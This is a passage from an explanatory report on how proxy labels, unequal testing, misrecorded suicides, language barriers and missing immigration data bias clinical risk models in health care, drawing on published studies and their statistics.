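| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
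| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training on chronic conditions rather than total spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The change did little harm by the programme's own standards, since the selected patients still accounted for 18.2% of avoidable spending. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergencies would do even better to train on avoidable spending.

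The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it depends on diagnoses, so the detection formula applies to it too. If doctors at this hospital missed more illness among Black patients, the true difference at equal scores was larger than one condition, and a model trained on the count would still understate Black patients' need.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

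The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the spending label with an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. This test used past data and didn't measure how many hospitals changed their programmes.

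In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) warned that AI could do more harm than good in health care without a concerted effort to make it safe. In KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discusses how far the industry has come since the study. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, November 2026) repeats the central warning that a model can predict a proxy label accurately and still misrepresent illness if access to care affects the proxy.

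Other recent accounts suggest that hospitals' checks for bias have not kept up with their use of AI. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), health policy researcher Paige Nong calls the situation "a blinking red light". Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

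### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Insurers can calculate spending for every member, even if it is zero, but many diagnoses are recorded only if someone ordered a test. Researchers call these diagnoses "selective labels". Developers face an awkward choice between counting all untested patients as healthy and leaving them out of the training data.

Models for conditions such as sepsis often count untested patients as healthy. This causes racial bias if doctors test one racial group less often than another with the same illness. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, looked for such differences in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor.

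White patients had more tests of almost every kind, but they were also about nine years older. The researchers therefore paired each visit by a Black patient with a visit by a White patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5), and excluded visits without a match. In Boston, matching shrank the gap in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The table shows the share of matched visits with each test.

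| Test | Boston: White | Boston: Black | Boston: difference | Michigan: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | +1.7 points | +2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 63.2% | 61.7% | +1.5 points | +1.9 points |
| Blood culture (bacteria in the blood) | 10.3% | 9.5% | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

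A plus sign means White patients had more tests. The results were similar at two hospitals, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The study can't show that race alone caused the differences, because the researchers did not match patients on insurance, language or past illness. The triage score could also be biased, but the results were similar without it.

Differences in hospital admission explain part of the testing gap. In the matched Boston visits, 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of Black patients were admitted, and some of the testing differences narrowed when the researchers looked at admitted and discharged patients separately. These differences can still be harmful, because if doctors admit Black patients less readily than equally ill White patients, Black patients get fewer tests as a result.

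Chang, Sjoding and Wiens had earlier called this problem "disparate censorship", because a missing test hides, or censors, a diagnosis, and tests are missing more often in one group. They reported that in their simulation, unequal testing had ample potential to make a model perform worse for some groups. The bias can also reinforce itself. If a model predicts a lower risk of infection for Black patients because fewer of them had blood cultures, doctors who rely on it may order even fewer cultures for them.

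### Evidence against a general testing gap

The lactate study, a preprint by Abu Hussein and colleagues, found no such disadvantage in intensive care. Lactate is a standard blood test in sepsis, and a high level suggests that tissues are short of oxygen. Among 15,601 patients with sepsis, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 0.96 times as high for patients with limited English as for other patients (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.07), which is compatible with no difference.

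Black patients were slightly more likely to have the test than White patients, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (1.06 to 1.34). If 70% of White patients had the test, this would mean that about 74% of comparable Black patients did. Hispanic and Asian patients were not clearly more or less likely to have the test than White patients. Repeat testing was similar across racial groups and levels of English, although patients with private insurance had 7% more repeat tests.

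The preprint analyzes which patients had a lactate test, but its table of patient characteristics lists no missing lactate values on the first day. It does not explain this inconsistency.

Even if the result is sound, it doesn't contradict the emergency department study. Both studies used records from the same Boston hospital, but at different stages of care. In an emergency department, a doctor must decide whether a patient with a vague complaint might be seriously ill. Patients in the lactate study were already in intensive care and met the criteria for sepsis, for which guidelines recommend a lactate test. Researchers usually identify suspected infections in such databases from cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose infection nobody investigated would be missing from the study.

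In these studies, whether doctors test minority patients more or less than other patients depends on the test. Doctors' discretion probably matters more than severity of illness. A developer needs to check the particular test behind the label.

### Why leaving out untested patients can backfire

Training a model only on tested patients avoids labeling anyone healthy without evidence. But tested patients are unusual, because a doctor had a reason to test them. Schubert and colleagues show that training only on these patients can reverse a model's predictions.

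Researchers trained three models to analyse electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from emergency patients in an American hospital. They trained the models only on patients who had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The label was whether doctors then opened or bypassed a blocked artery. Among catheterised patients, the models reached AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

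The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits without catheterisation or a stress test. These patients had no artery label, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing, and patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with normal-looking ECGs, 100 have a heart condition that an ECG can't show. Doctors notice worrying symptoms in 60 of those 100 and send them for catheterisation, along with 90 of the other 900. The condition is therefore present in 40% of the 150 tested patients but fewer than 5% of the 850 untested patients. A model trained only on the tested patients, with no information about symptoms, will predict a high risk for any patient with a normal-looking ECG.

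Schubert and colleagues did not compare racial groups, but the same mechanism could produce racial bias if doctors wait for more alarming symptoms before testing patients from one group. Tested patients from that group would then be sicker than tested patients from other groups with identical ECGs, and more of the group's sick patients would remain untested. In the researchers' simulation, weighting the tested patients to resemble everyone else prevented the reversal only when the weights included the information that had led doctors to order the test.

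### Deaths with an uncertain cause

A label based on cause of death depends on a judgement, even though almost every death reaches an official register. Suicide is one of the hardest causes to establish. A medical examiner or coroner looks for a note, a psychiatric history, toxicology results and reliable witnesses. Without enough evidence, the official may record an injury of undetermined intent.

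Rockett, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, analysed 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as either suicide or undetermined. The share recorded as undetermined, calculated from the published counts, was 12.0% for White people, 24.5% for Black people and 12.7% for Hispanic people. After adjustment for age, sex, education, method of injury and any psychiatric illness on the death certificate, the odds of a death being recorded as undetermined were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people.

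Differences in evidence may explain part of this. In separate data from fewer than 20 states, 31% of White people who died by suicide had left a note, compared with 18% of Black people and 21% of Hispanic people. Death certificates mentioned psychiatric illness in 7.0% of White suicides, 3.2% of Black suicides and 2.7% of Hispanic suicides. People whose death certificates did not mention psychiatric illness had about three times the odds of an undetermined verdict.

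Poor access to psychiatric care could therefore make both the inputs and the labels of a suicide model less accurate. A person who never saw a psychiatrist has fewer recorded warning signs, and their death is less likely to be counted as a suicide. Rockett and colleagues cite a study of Tennessee's Medicaid programme in which 29% of Black people who died by suicide or possible suicide had used prescribed antidepressants in the previous year, compared with 51% of White people. Treatment records differed even though everyone in the study had the same type of insurance.

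An "undetermined" verdict is only a stand-in for a missed suicide, since some of these deaths are accidental overdoses, and the proportion may differ by race. Deaths from poisoning and other less violent methods were far more likely to be ruled undetermined. The death files also lack country of birth and length of residence in the United States, so the researchers could not tell whether immigration history explained any of the differences.

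Rockett and colleagues suggest that poor data might explain much of the gap between Black and White suicide rates, but that would require many suicides to be missed in categories other than undetermined deaths, such as accidental poisoning. The official rates were 5.3 per 100,000 for Black people and 13.5 for White people. Counting every undetermined death as a suicide would raise them to about 7.0 and 15.3, so the White rate would still be more than twice as high. If all the undetermined deaths were suicides, however, a model's labels based on official verdicts would miss a quarter of suicides among Black people and an eighth among White people.

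### When small testing gaps matter

The detection formula depends on ratios of testing rates, so a difference of one or two percentage points can matter. In the matched Boston visits, Black patients had about 3% fewer blood counts than White patients and about 8% fewer blood cultures, although the gap in blood cultures was smaller in percentage points. They had about 12% more troponin tests.

The effect also depends on which patients go untested. Suppose 1,000 White patients have 103 blood cultures, about 10 of which find an infection, and 1,000 equally ill Black patients have 95. If the eight missing cultures would have been positive as often as the rest, the Black patients' records miss about one infection in 13. If doctors skipped only cultures that were almost certain to be negative, the records miss almost none. If half of the missing cultures would have been positive, the records miss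 about four infections in ten.

More testing can distort a label too. Extra troponin tests for Black patients could uncover real heart damage that doctors miss in White patients, or produce more false alarms. Either would raise the recorded rate of heart damage among Black patients. A hospital could therefore have one model that understates Black patients' risk of infection and another that overstates their risk of heart damage relative to White patients.

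A distorted label changes few decisions if most patients' risks are far from the threshold for action. If 8% of infections go unrecorded, a model would predict a risk of about 9.2% for a patient whose true risk is 10%. That would change the decision if the hospital's threshold is 9.5%, but not if it is 5% or 20%. Patients whose true risk is just above the threshold are the most likely to miss out, and a busy programme with few places may have many of them.

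Hospital records alone can't show which of these situations applies. A recorded rate of 12% could mean that 12% of patients are ill and doctors detect every case, or that 20% are ill and doctors detect 60% of them. Knowing who was tested narrows the possibilities only a little. If 9.5% of patients had a blood culture and 1% of all patients had a positive result, the true infection rate could in principle be anywhere from 1%, if none of the untested patients were infected, to 91.5%, if all of them were. Medical knowledge rules out the highest rates, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference in infection rates between two racial groups.

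The share of tests that come back positive can suggest that doctors use different standards for testing different groups, but it can't prove it. If Black patients' blood cultures were positive more often, doctors might be waiting for stronger signs of infection before testing them. The same result would appear if doctors applied one standard to everyone and the Black patients who met it were sicker. Chang and colleagues therefore measured differences in testing and did not estimate how many patients a model would misclassify. They could not tell whether Black patients had too few cultures or White patients had too many. Researchers would need diagnoses that did not depend on a doctor's decision to test, for example from a random sample of patients who were all tested.

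## Language barriers: from the consultation to the recorded diagnosis

A doctor's decision to order a test usually starts with what the patient says. If the doctor and patient don't share a language, part of the patient's account may never reach the record. Most of the information lost at this stage, such as an illness the patient couldn't describe, affects a model's inputs. The loss can also change the label the model is trained to predict, because a doctor who doesn't understand a symptom may miss the diagnosis.

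### The language field

Staff normally ask about language at registration, and the answer goes into the field that a risk model or subgroup audit would use. Ford, Bodley and colleagues checked this field at three community hospitals in Toronto, where staff must ask every patient (*Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record*, 2025). An investigator went room to room asking 323 inpatients, or the people making decisions for them, which language they preferred for health care.

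| | Prefers English | Prefers another language |
|---|---|---|
| Record lists English | 192 | 38 |
| Record lists another language | 7 | 86 |

The field was right for 97% of the patients who preferred English but only 69% of those who preferred another language (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%). Limaye, Matias and colleagues (2024), in *Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality by Race and Ethnicity*, compared the field with medical notes for 131 sepsis patients in Boston and found errors in the same direction. The field and the notes disagreed for eight patients, all of whom the field wrongly listed as proficient in English. The notes recorded limited English for only 19 of the 131, so the field missed about two in five of them.

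The accuracy of the language field also varies between hospitals. Ford and colleagues cite an earlier audit of two academic hospitals in Toronto, in which the field identified 81% of patients with a non-English preference at one and 12% at the other. A model that relied on the field at the first hospital would lack the language preference of most of these patients at the second.

These errors make differences between language groups look smaller than they are. If 20% of patients who prefer another language returned to hospital, compared with 10% of those who prefer English, the Toronto error rates would shrink the apparent gap from ten percentage points to less than eight. This is mainly because the group recorded as preferring English would include many patients who prefer another language. A subgroup audit would understate a model's errors for the same reason.

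Patients recorded in the wrong language group may be the ones who most need help. Yeoh and Stafford (2026), in *Exploring health inequalities by language proficiency*, studied the records of 314,754 adults in Brent, a London borough where a third of residents have a main language other than English. They found 1,476 people whose records listed English as their first language but also contained an entry suggesting poor English, usually a need for an interpreter. Yeoh and Stafford suspect that these people registered in English without anyone to help them. But disability could explain some of these contradictions, because 6.0% of this group had a recorded learning disability, compared with 1.3% of people who had English as their first language and no such entry.

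For another 31% of the Brent adults, the record gave no first language and no sign of poor English. They had entries in their family doctor's records on a median of 7 days in the year, half the median for proficient English speakers whose first language was English. A blank language field may therefore reflect how rarely someone sees a doctor more than which language they speak.

### Whether anyone calls an interpreter

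Even a correct language field helps only if staff act on it. In *Inclusion of Language Preference in Clinical One-Liners*, Linares, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues (2026) studied 2,336 admissions to a Boston hospital of patients electronically flagged as preferring a language other than English. They checked whether clinicians also named the language in the "one-liner", the opening sentence of a note, which gives the patient's age, sex and main problem.

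Clinicians did so in 21.2% of cases. The paper's abstract applies this figure to admission notes, but the results section applies it to all 23,054 notes with an identifiable opening line. Only 25.6% of those notes mentioned that the clinician had used an interpreter.

When the opening line of the admission note named the patient's language, the hospital's billing records showed 16% more interpreter sessions per day (95% confidence interval 3% to 31%). This doesn't prove that naming the language led to the extra sessions, because clinicians who pay attention to language may both name it and call interpreters more often. Linares and colleagues warn that naming the language could trigger assumptions about a patient's ethnicity or immigration status.

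A chart that doesn't mention an interpreter is weak evidence that none was present. Jaradeh, Hsiang and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility of Dot Phrases and SmartPhrases in Improving Physician Documentation*, surveyed emergency clinicians and audited charts. Most of the clinicians said they used an interpreter "almost always" or "often", but the audit found interpreter use documented in 35% of charts. Some clinicians may have overstated their use, but others probably used an interpreter and didn't write it down.

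This makes interpreter mentions a poor input for a risk model, and they are also hard to compare between languages. In the Boston study, if the admission note named the patient's language, notes for speakers of languages other than Spanish had about three times the odds of mentioning an interpreter. Notes for Spanish speakers showed no clear difference. Linares and colleagues suggest that more clinicians speak Spanish and so rely less on interpreters.

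### The patient's history

Some of the clearest evidence of lost information comes from German ambulances, where interpreters are rarely available. In *Lost in translation?*, Müller, Schröder and colleagues (2023) checked the logs of 1,430 emergency calls for children and teenagers in Lower Saxony for three pieces of information that paramedics should get from the child or a caregiver.

| Information in the log | Foreign-language patients (45) | German-speaking patients (1,365 with complete data) |
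|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing conditions | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Current medication | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| Events before the emergency | 68.9% | 94.9% |

One in five of the foreign-language logs contained none of the three, compared with about one in thirty of the others. The gaps in pre-existing conditions and prior events remained after adjustment for age, sex and level of consciousness, but the difference in medication could be due to chance. The estimates are rough because there were only 45 foreign-language cases. The 31.1% is 14 children, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 46%.

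The logs had no field for language, so Müller and colleagues counted a barrier only if the paramedics mentioned communication difficulties or a third person interpreting. Families who got by in a mixture of German and English would often have been counted as German-speaking. The figures therefore cover barriers serious enough for paramedics to write down, and the loss for an average family with limited German may be smaller.

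A hospital with interpreters can do much better. In *Obtaining History with a Language Barrier in the Emergency Department*, Litzau, Turner and colleagues (2018) had medical students observe 753 consultations for chest or abdominal pain in an Indiana emergency department. Neither the doctors nor the students knew what the study was about. Doctors covered 60% of the items on a history checklist when patients spoke Spanish and 57% when they spoke English. They asked about past medical history in 94% of consultations with each group.

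The Indiana study counted questions, but a patient may not answer them fully or accurately. The review *Complications of exercise and pharmacologic stress echocardiography* cites a study of 583 patients in which those with limited English had 2.8 times the odds of not reporting a history of cardiovascular disease. These patients may have misunderstood the question, or may never have understood the diagnosis when a doctor first made it.

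In *Unveiling the gaps*, Jiang, Sats and colleagues (2025) observed how emergency staff at two New York hospitals explained diagnoses and next steps to 175 patients being discharged. Among patients who preferred a language other than English, 12% of the spoken explanations and 55% of the written instructions were not in the patient's language. Staff told 42% of these patients which symptoms meant they should return, compared with 63% of English speakers.

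Poor discharge instructions could also distort a readmission label, although Jiang and colleagues did not follow the patients to find out. A patient who doesn't know the warning signs might stay at home when they need care, so a readmission would be missing from the record. They might instead get sicker and come back as an emergency, which would add a readmission.

### The note, and models that read it

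Many newer models read clinical notes as well as coded fields, so the amount of text on file matters. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes available to doctors at 730,968 emergency visits in a Wisconsin health system. The medians were 69 notes and 11,658 total words when the patient needed an interpreter, compared with 188 notes and 29,194 total words when the patient did not.

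The main difference for patients who needed interpreters was that they had fewer notes, with no sign that each note was shorter. But Patterson and colleagues did not adjust the figures for age or any other factor, so language may explain only part of the difference. Patients without a primary care doctor in the health system had a median of 44 notes, compared with 352 for those who had one, and newcomers to an area would often not have one. Similarly, *Quality of Serious Illness Communication with Hospitalized Limited English Proficient Patients* found that a larger share of inpatients with limited English had no earlier diagnoses on file in the health system.

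A model can't extract a fact that nobody wrote down. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* illustrates this limit for social needs, such as help with housing or transport. The researchers ran a program on patients' notes and compared its findings with survey answers from 414 patients in Florida. The program agreed more consistently with patients who reported no problem than with those who reported one. Its highest sensitivity was only 55%, for alcohol use. The published summary doesn't separate the results by language, but such a program would presumably find even less for patients with less text on file.

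*Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) found that notes about non-English-speaking patients used shorter words and fewer proper nouns, and scored as easier to read. Clinicians might be simplifying their language to match the conversation, or recording less detail. The paper suggests that programs that extract medical decisions from notes could therefore work less well for some groups, but it compared only writing style across language groups, not the programs' performance.

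Experimental evidence suggests that a patient's way of speaking has little effect on AI diagnosis if all the facts are present. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight AI models on 400 real cases in six styles of patient speech and two languages. The style did not change the diagnostic accuracy of the leading models. However, the models always received a complete record, which a patient with a language barrier may not have. The experiment also varied the patient's words, whereas a hospital model usually works from the clinician's words.

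*Write It Like You See It* (2022) gives more reason for concern about clinicians' wording. It reported that detectable differences between notes about patients of different races led models to make different recommendations. Few studies have tested whether the same happens with notes about patients who speak different languages, partly because researchers often lack the data. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* studied a program that finds conditions such as frailty in hospital notes. It could not compare the program's accuracy by preferred language or any other patient characteristic because the organisations that controlled the data did not allow the researchers to link the notes to individual patients.

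### Questionnaires and the coma scale

Some tests depend on language as much as a conversation does. At a free clinic in South Carolina, every patient fills in a two-question depression form, which asks how often in the past two weeks they have felt down or taken little pleasure in things. A total score of at least 3 out of 6 counts as positive. *Assessing the Prevalence of Depression Among English- and Spanish-Speaking Patients* (Parekh, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clinic had the form only in English. Of the 71 patients who preferred English, 18 (25%) screened positive, compared with 2 of the 38 who preferred Spanish (5%).

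The Spanish speakers may have misunderstood the form, or answered less openly because a relative was translating. They may also have been less willing to admit to depression in any language, or depressed less often. Parekh and colleagues cite research showing higher rates of depression among Latino immigrants than among non-Hispanic White people, so the last explanation is less likely. But they did not give anyone a Spanish form or a diagnostic interview, so they can't tell how many cases the English form missed.

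That leaves the effect of translation unmeasured. Parekh and colleagues cite a 2023 review of the accuracy of Spanish versions of the form, but describe the research as limited. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving the same patients the form in English and Spanish, then interviewing them in their own language. Some patients don't complete a questionnaire at all. *Language Barriers and Other Determinants of Post–Intensive Care Unit Follow-Up*, a study at a Mayo Clinic service for people recovering from intensive care, found that patients with a language barrier attended less often and, when they did attend, completed fewer surveys.

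A questionnaire score can be an input to one model and the label that another is trained to predict. If a patient scores too low because they misunderstood the form, they would look healthier than they are in the data for either model. Even a correct score may not lead to further documentation, and at the South Carolina clinic only 10 of the 20 positive results led to a documented follow-up plan.

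The Glasgow Coma Scale could distort risk estimates in the opposite direction. It rates how readily a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, for a total between 3 and 15. A patient gets the full five points for speech by correctly answering simple questions, such as what month it is, and loses a point for seeming confused. Someone who doesn't understand the question could therefore seem less alert than they are, and a model that uses the score would overestimate their risk.

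No study appears to have scored the same patients on the Glasgow Coma Scale with and without an interpreter. *Glasgow Coma Scale in Brazilian Portuguese*, which describes an official translation, warns that using the scale in a foreign language can cause errors, but doesn't measure them. *Limitations of the Glasgow Coma Scale* notes that aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can lower the score by more than the injury warrants. Aphasia is only an analogy for a language barrier, because people with aphasia have a brain injury as well as a communication problem.

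In the available comparisons, patients with a language barrier have higher scores. In the German ambulance study, 98% of the foreign-language children had the maximum score of 15, compared with 89% of the others. *Medical Characteristics of Foreign Language Patients in Paramedic Care*, a related study of German ambulance patients, offers a likely explanation. Paramedics have little reason to record a language problem when a patient is unconscious or badly injured, so the sickest foreign-language patients end up in the comparison group. These scores therefore don't show whether a language barrier lowers the verbal rating.

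### Illnesses that doctors find by talking

Doctors can diagnose diabetes from a blood sample, but they diagnose anxiety and depression mainly from what a patient tells them. If language barriers hide illness, they should hide anxiety and depression more than diabetes. The Brent records can be used to compare three groups of adults: those whose first language was English, those with another first language but no sign of poor English, and those with an entry in the past four years suggesting poor English. The median age in each group was 41 or 42.

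| Recorded condition | English first language | Other first language, no sign of poor English | Recent entry suggesting poor English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 17% | 7.9% | 11% |
| Depression | 15% | 7.6% | 14% |
| Serious mental illness | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Dementia | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Coronary heart disease | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Obesity | 14% | 11% | 21% |

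After Yeoh and Stafford adjusted for age and sex, people with poor English still had less recorded anxiety, depression and serious mental illness than people whose first language was English, but more diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Lack of contact with doctors probably doesn't explain the lower rates of recorded mental illness, because people with poor English had entries in their family doctor's records on a median of 17 days in the year, compared with 14 for those whose first language was English. Yeoh and Stafford think doctors may be missing mental illness in this group. They note that Urdu has no equivalent concept for "anxiety" and Gujarati none for "depression", and that stigma discourages some people from seeking help.

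The pattern fits under-diagnosis, but people with poor English also had lower recorded rates of asthma and cancer, which doctors confirm with tests. Among people with another first language, those who spoke English well had less recorded depression in the raw figures than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty speaking English were the main cause. Differences in who migrates, or in how communities regard mental illness, may matter more than the conversation with the doctor. The study can't separate these possibilities because it did not interview anyone to find out who was actually depressed.

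Cognitive decline is even harder to judge. Doctors test for it by asking patients to remember words or name objects, so a patient tested in a second language could wrongly appear to have dementia. A family doctor who can't follow the conversation might also miss early signs. These errors could partly cancel out in the totals, so the small difference in recorded dementia between the first and last columns doesn't show whether either occurred.

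No laboratory test measures pain, so the record depends on the patient's description. In an Indiana study by Litzau and colleagues, doctors asked about pain severity in 31% of consultations with Spanish speakers and 33% of those with English speakers. The similar rates are reassuring, but the researchers didn't compare the patients' answers with what the doctors wrote down.

### Deaths from sepsis

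Hospital records include a patient's death whatever language the patient spoke, so deaths are a better test of whether patients with limited English really do worse. Three American studies compared deaths among patients with sepsis. Jacobs, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *The Association between Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality*, analysed records from San Francisco, and Limaye and colleagues then repeated the comparison in Boston. The third, from San Diego, was a conference presentation that Danford (2025), in *Study*, summarised for a trade publication.

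| | San Francisco, 2012–2016 | Boston, 2016–2019 | San Diego, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,974 | 2,709 | 3,640 |
| With limited English | 1,716 | 327 | 688 |
| Deaths, limited English | 16% | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| Deaths, English-proficient | 9% | 19.6% | 18.0% |
| Odds ratio for death | 1.31, adjusted | 1.12, unadjusted | 1.41, adjusted |

The Boston study found no significant overall difference, while the San Diego study found 41% higher odds of death after adjustment. The results conflict less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval in Boston (0.88 to 1.42) just includes the San Diego estimate of 1.41. Limaye and colleagues had planned the Boston study to detect a difference of ten percentage points, and the difference in San Diego was less than four. The San Diego result was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.044).

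Errors in the language field could also have hidden part of a difference in Boston. If the eight errors in the sample of 131 were typical, about 160 of the 2,382 patients in the English-proficient group had limited English. Including them would increase the study's count of patients with limited English, which was 327, by about half.

When Limaye and colleagues divided the Boston patients by race, they found that 30.5% of non-Hispanic White patients with limited English died, compared with 20.0% of those proficient in English. Among patients from racial and ethnic minorities, 16.7% died in both language groups. The 30.5% figure represents only 29 deaths among 95 White patients, many of whom spoke Arabic or Russian. The San Francisco and Boston studies both found no clear difference by English proficiency among Latino patients. Yet 68% of the San Diego patients with limited English were Hispanic,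 so the mix of ethnic groups doesn't easily explain why the studies differ.

In San Francisco, language also accounted for much of an apparent effect of race. Before adjustment, Asian patients had 57% higher odds of death than White patients. Adjusting for English proficiency reduced this to 23%, and further adjusting for age, illness and other factors removed the difference. Only half of the Asian patients had limited English, so a model that used race but not language could also assign extra risk to the half who spoke English well.

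Two recording problems could bias the San Francisco estimate in opposite directions. Jacobs and colleagues adjusted for other illnesses on file, so if patients with limited English had more unrecorded illness, the analysis would wrongly attribute some of the resulting deaths to language. They also adjusted for a score of organ failure that includes the coma scale. If a language barrier made some patients seem confused, the score would exaggerate how ill they were, and the adjustment would hide part of any real excess in deaths. (Unequal testing is a less likely problem in intensive care, given the finding that lactate testing there hardly differed by English proficiency.)

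To see whether communication mattered, Jacobs and colleagues looked separately at patients on ventilators, who can't speak whatever their language. Among them, the odds ratio fell to 1.15 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.72). This fits with language barriers causing harm through conversation, but the interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as in the whole cohort.

Evidence from other conditions is mixed. *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* cites a review in which 13 of 16 hospital studies found no link between language and mortality. *Non-English Preferred Language and Hospital Mortality in Candidemia*, a study of fungal bloodstream infections, found that patients who preferred a language other than English had more than three times the odds of death. But they made up only about 19 of its 237 cases, and the confidence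 interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.03 to 10.08. A moderately higher risk of death from sepsis seems plausible, but a higher risk across hospital care in general is not well supported.

### Why the cause of a difference matters

If patients with limited English really die more often from sepsis, a model that predicts a higher risk for them is correct. The hospital should use the warning and look for the cause, such as late arrival or symptoms that staff didn't understand.

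If doctors miss more depression among patients with limited English, a model that uses language as an input will learn the lower recorded rate. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to assess for depression would assess fewer of these patients and miss even more cases. To fix this, the hospital would need to repeat the assessments with an interpreter and correct the labels before retraining the model.

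Both problems can affect the same patient. If someone's heart failure never comes up in a hurried consultation, their record makes them look healthier than they are, and they may be more likely to die because the staff don't know about it. Better interpreting could therefore lower the death rate while raising the number of recorded illnesses. A hospital that judged the change only by diagnosis codes would wrongly conclude that its patients had become sicker.

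## Immigration status: people who stay away and outcomes that are never recorded

US hospitals routinely ask patients which language they prefer, but the large record networks that researchers use have no field for immigration status. A patient born abroad may be a naturalised citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), a temporary visa or work permit holder, or undocumented (without permission to live in the country). These groups have different rights to insurance and different reasons to avoid hospitals, but the data used in a risk model usually don't show which group a patient belongs to.

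*Data invisibility in United States national healthcare datasets* (Al-Rousan, Banegas and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why immigrants are hard to see in health data. Many datasets don't measure immigration. Researchers instead use proxies such as language or surname, which put some people in the wrong group. Some immigrants also avoid being recorded because they fear that the government will use the data to find them.

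The inventory covers 14 national data sources. All the surveys record at least where a person was born. Medicaid claims, Medicare claims, the national mortality database and three large networks of electronic health records have no direct immigration variable. Developers train risk models on records and claims, so the models depend on the sources with the least information about immigration.

### Birthplace and Social Security numbers

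One stand-in for immigration status combines two hospital registration fields, birthplace and Social Security number. Haro-Ramos, Axeen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement*, applied it to adult emergency visits at Los Angeles County's public hospitals from May 2017 to December 2019. They classed patients as likely undocumented if the record did not give the US as their birthplace and lacked a nine-digit Social Security number, which immigrants can generally get only if they have permission to work. They then removed foreign-born patients with full Medicaid or Medicare, because undocumented adults could not enrol in either at the time. This left 174,406 visits by likely undocumented patients, compared with 200,852 by US-born patients.

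A missing Social Security number does not reliably show that a patient is undocumented. Haro-Ramos and colleagues excluded 41,825 visits by US-born patients, about 17% of the total, because the number was incomplete, although nearly everyone born in the country has one. Staff may not have asked for it, or the patient may have been too ill or unwilling to give it. Some lawful immigrants' numbers must also go unrecorded, and the rule then labels those patients undocumented. Excluding people with full Medicaid or Medicare removed 25,988 such visits, but lawful immigrants with private insurance or no insurance would have stayed in the undocumented group.

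Axeen, Gorman and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Imputation Approaches for Immigration Status in ED Visits*, compared a rule of this kind with a statistical method on 1.1 million visits to the same hospital system. The two gave similar estimates of how often undocumented patients were admitted or had a mental health or other behavioural diagnosis. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knew the patients' true status, so both methods could be wrong about the same people.

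A simpler rule uses only the payer. *Emergency Department Utilization Among Undocumented Latino Patients During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, another Los Angeles study, treated Latino patients as undocumented if emergency Medicaid was their main insurer. In the data that Haro-Ramos and colleagues used, this rule would miss about a third of visits by likely undocumented patients because emergency Medicaid didn't pay for them. Axeen and colleagues also warn against relying on the payer alone.

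### Language and surnames

In the Los Angeles data, about 90% of visits by likely undocumented patients involved a language other than English, compared with 6% of visits by US-born patients. This comparison makes preferred language look like a better stand-in for undocumented status than it is, because it leaves out most lawful immigrants, who are the hardest to distinguish from undocumented ones.

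In a California survey that asked Latino immigrants about their legal status, 82% of undocumented respondents did not speak English well, but neither did 70% of permanent residents and 48% of naturalised citizens (Lai, Tuohy and Waldinger, 2025, *Legal status disparities in preventive care usage among Latino immigrants in California*). Those percentages imply that only about a third of the Latino immigrants who spoke limited English were undocumented. A model that used limited English as a proxy for undocumented status would be wrong about the other two thirds.

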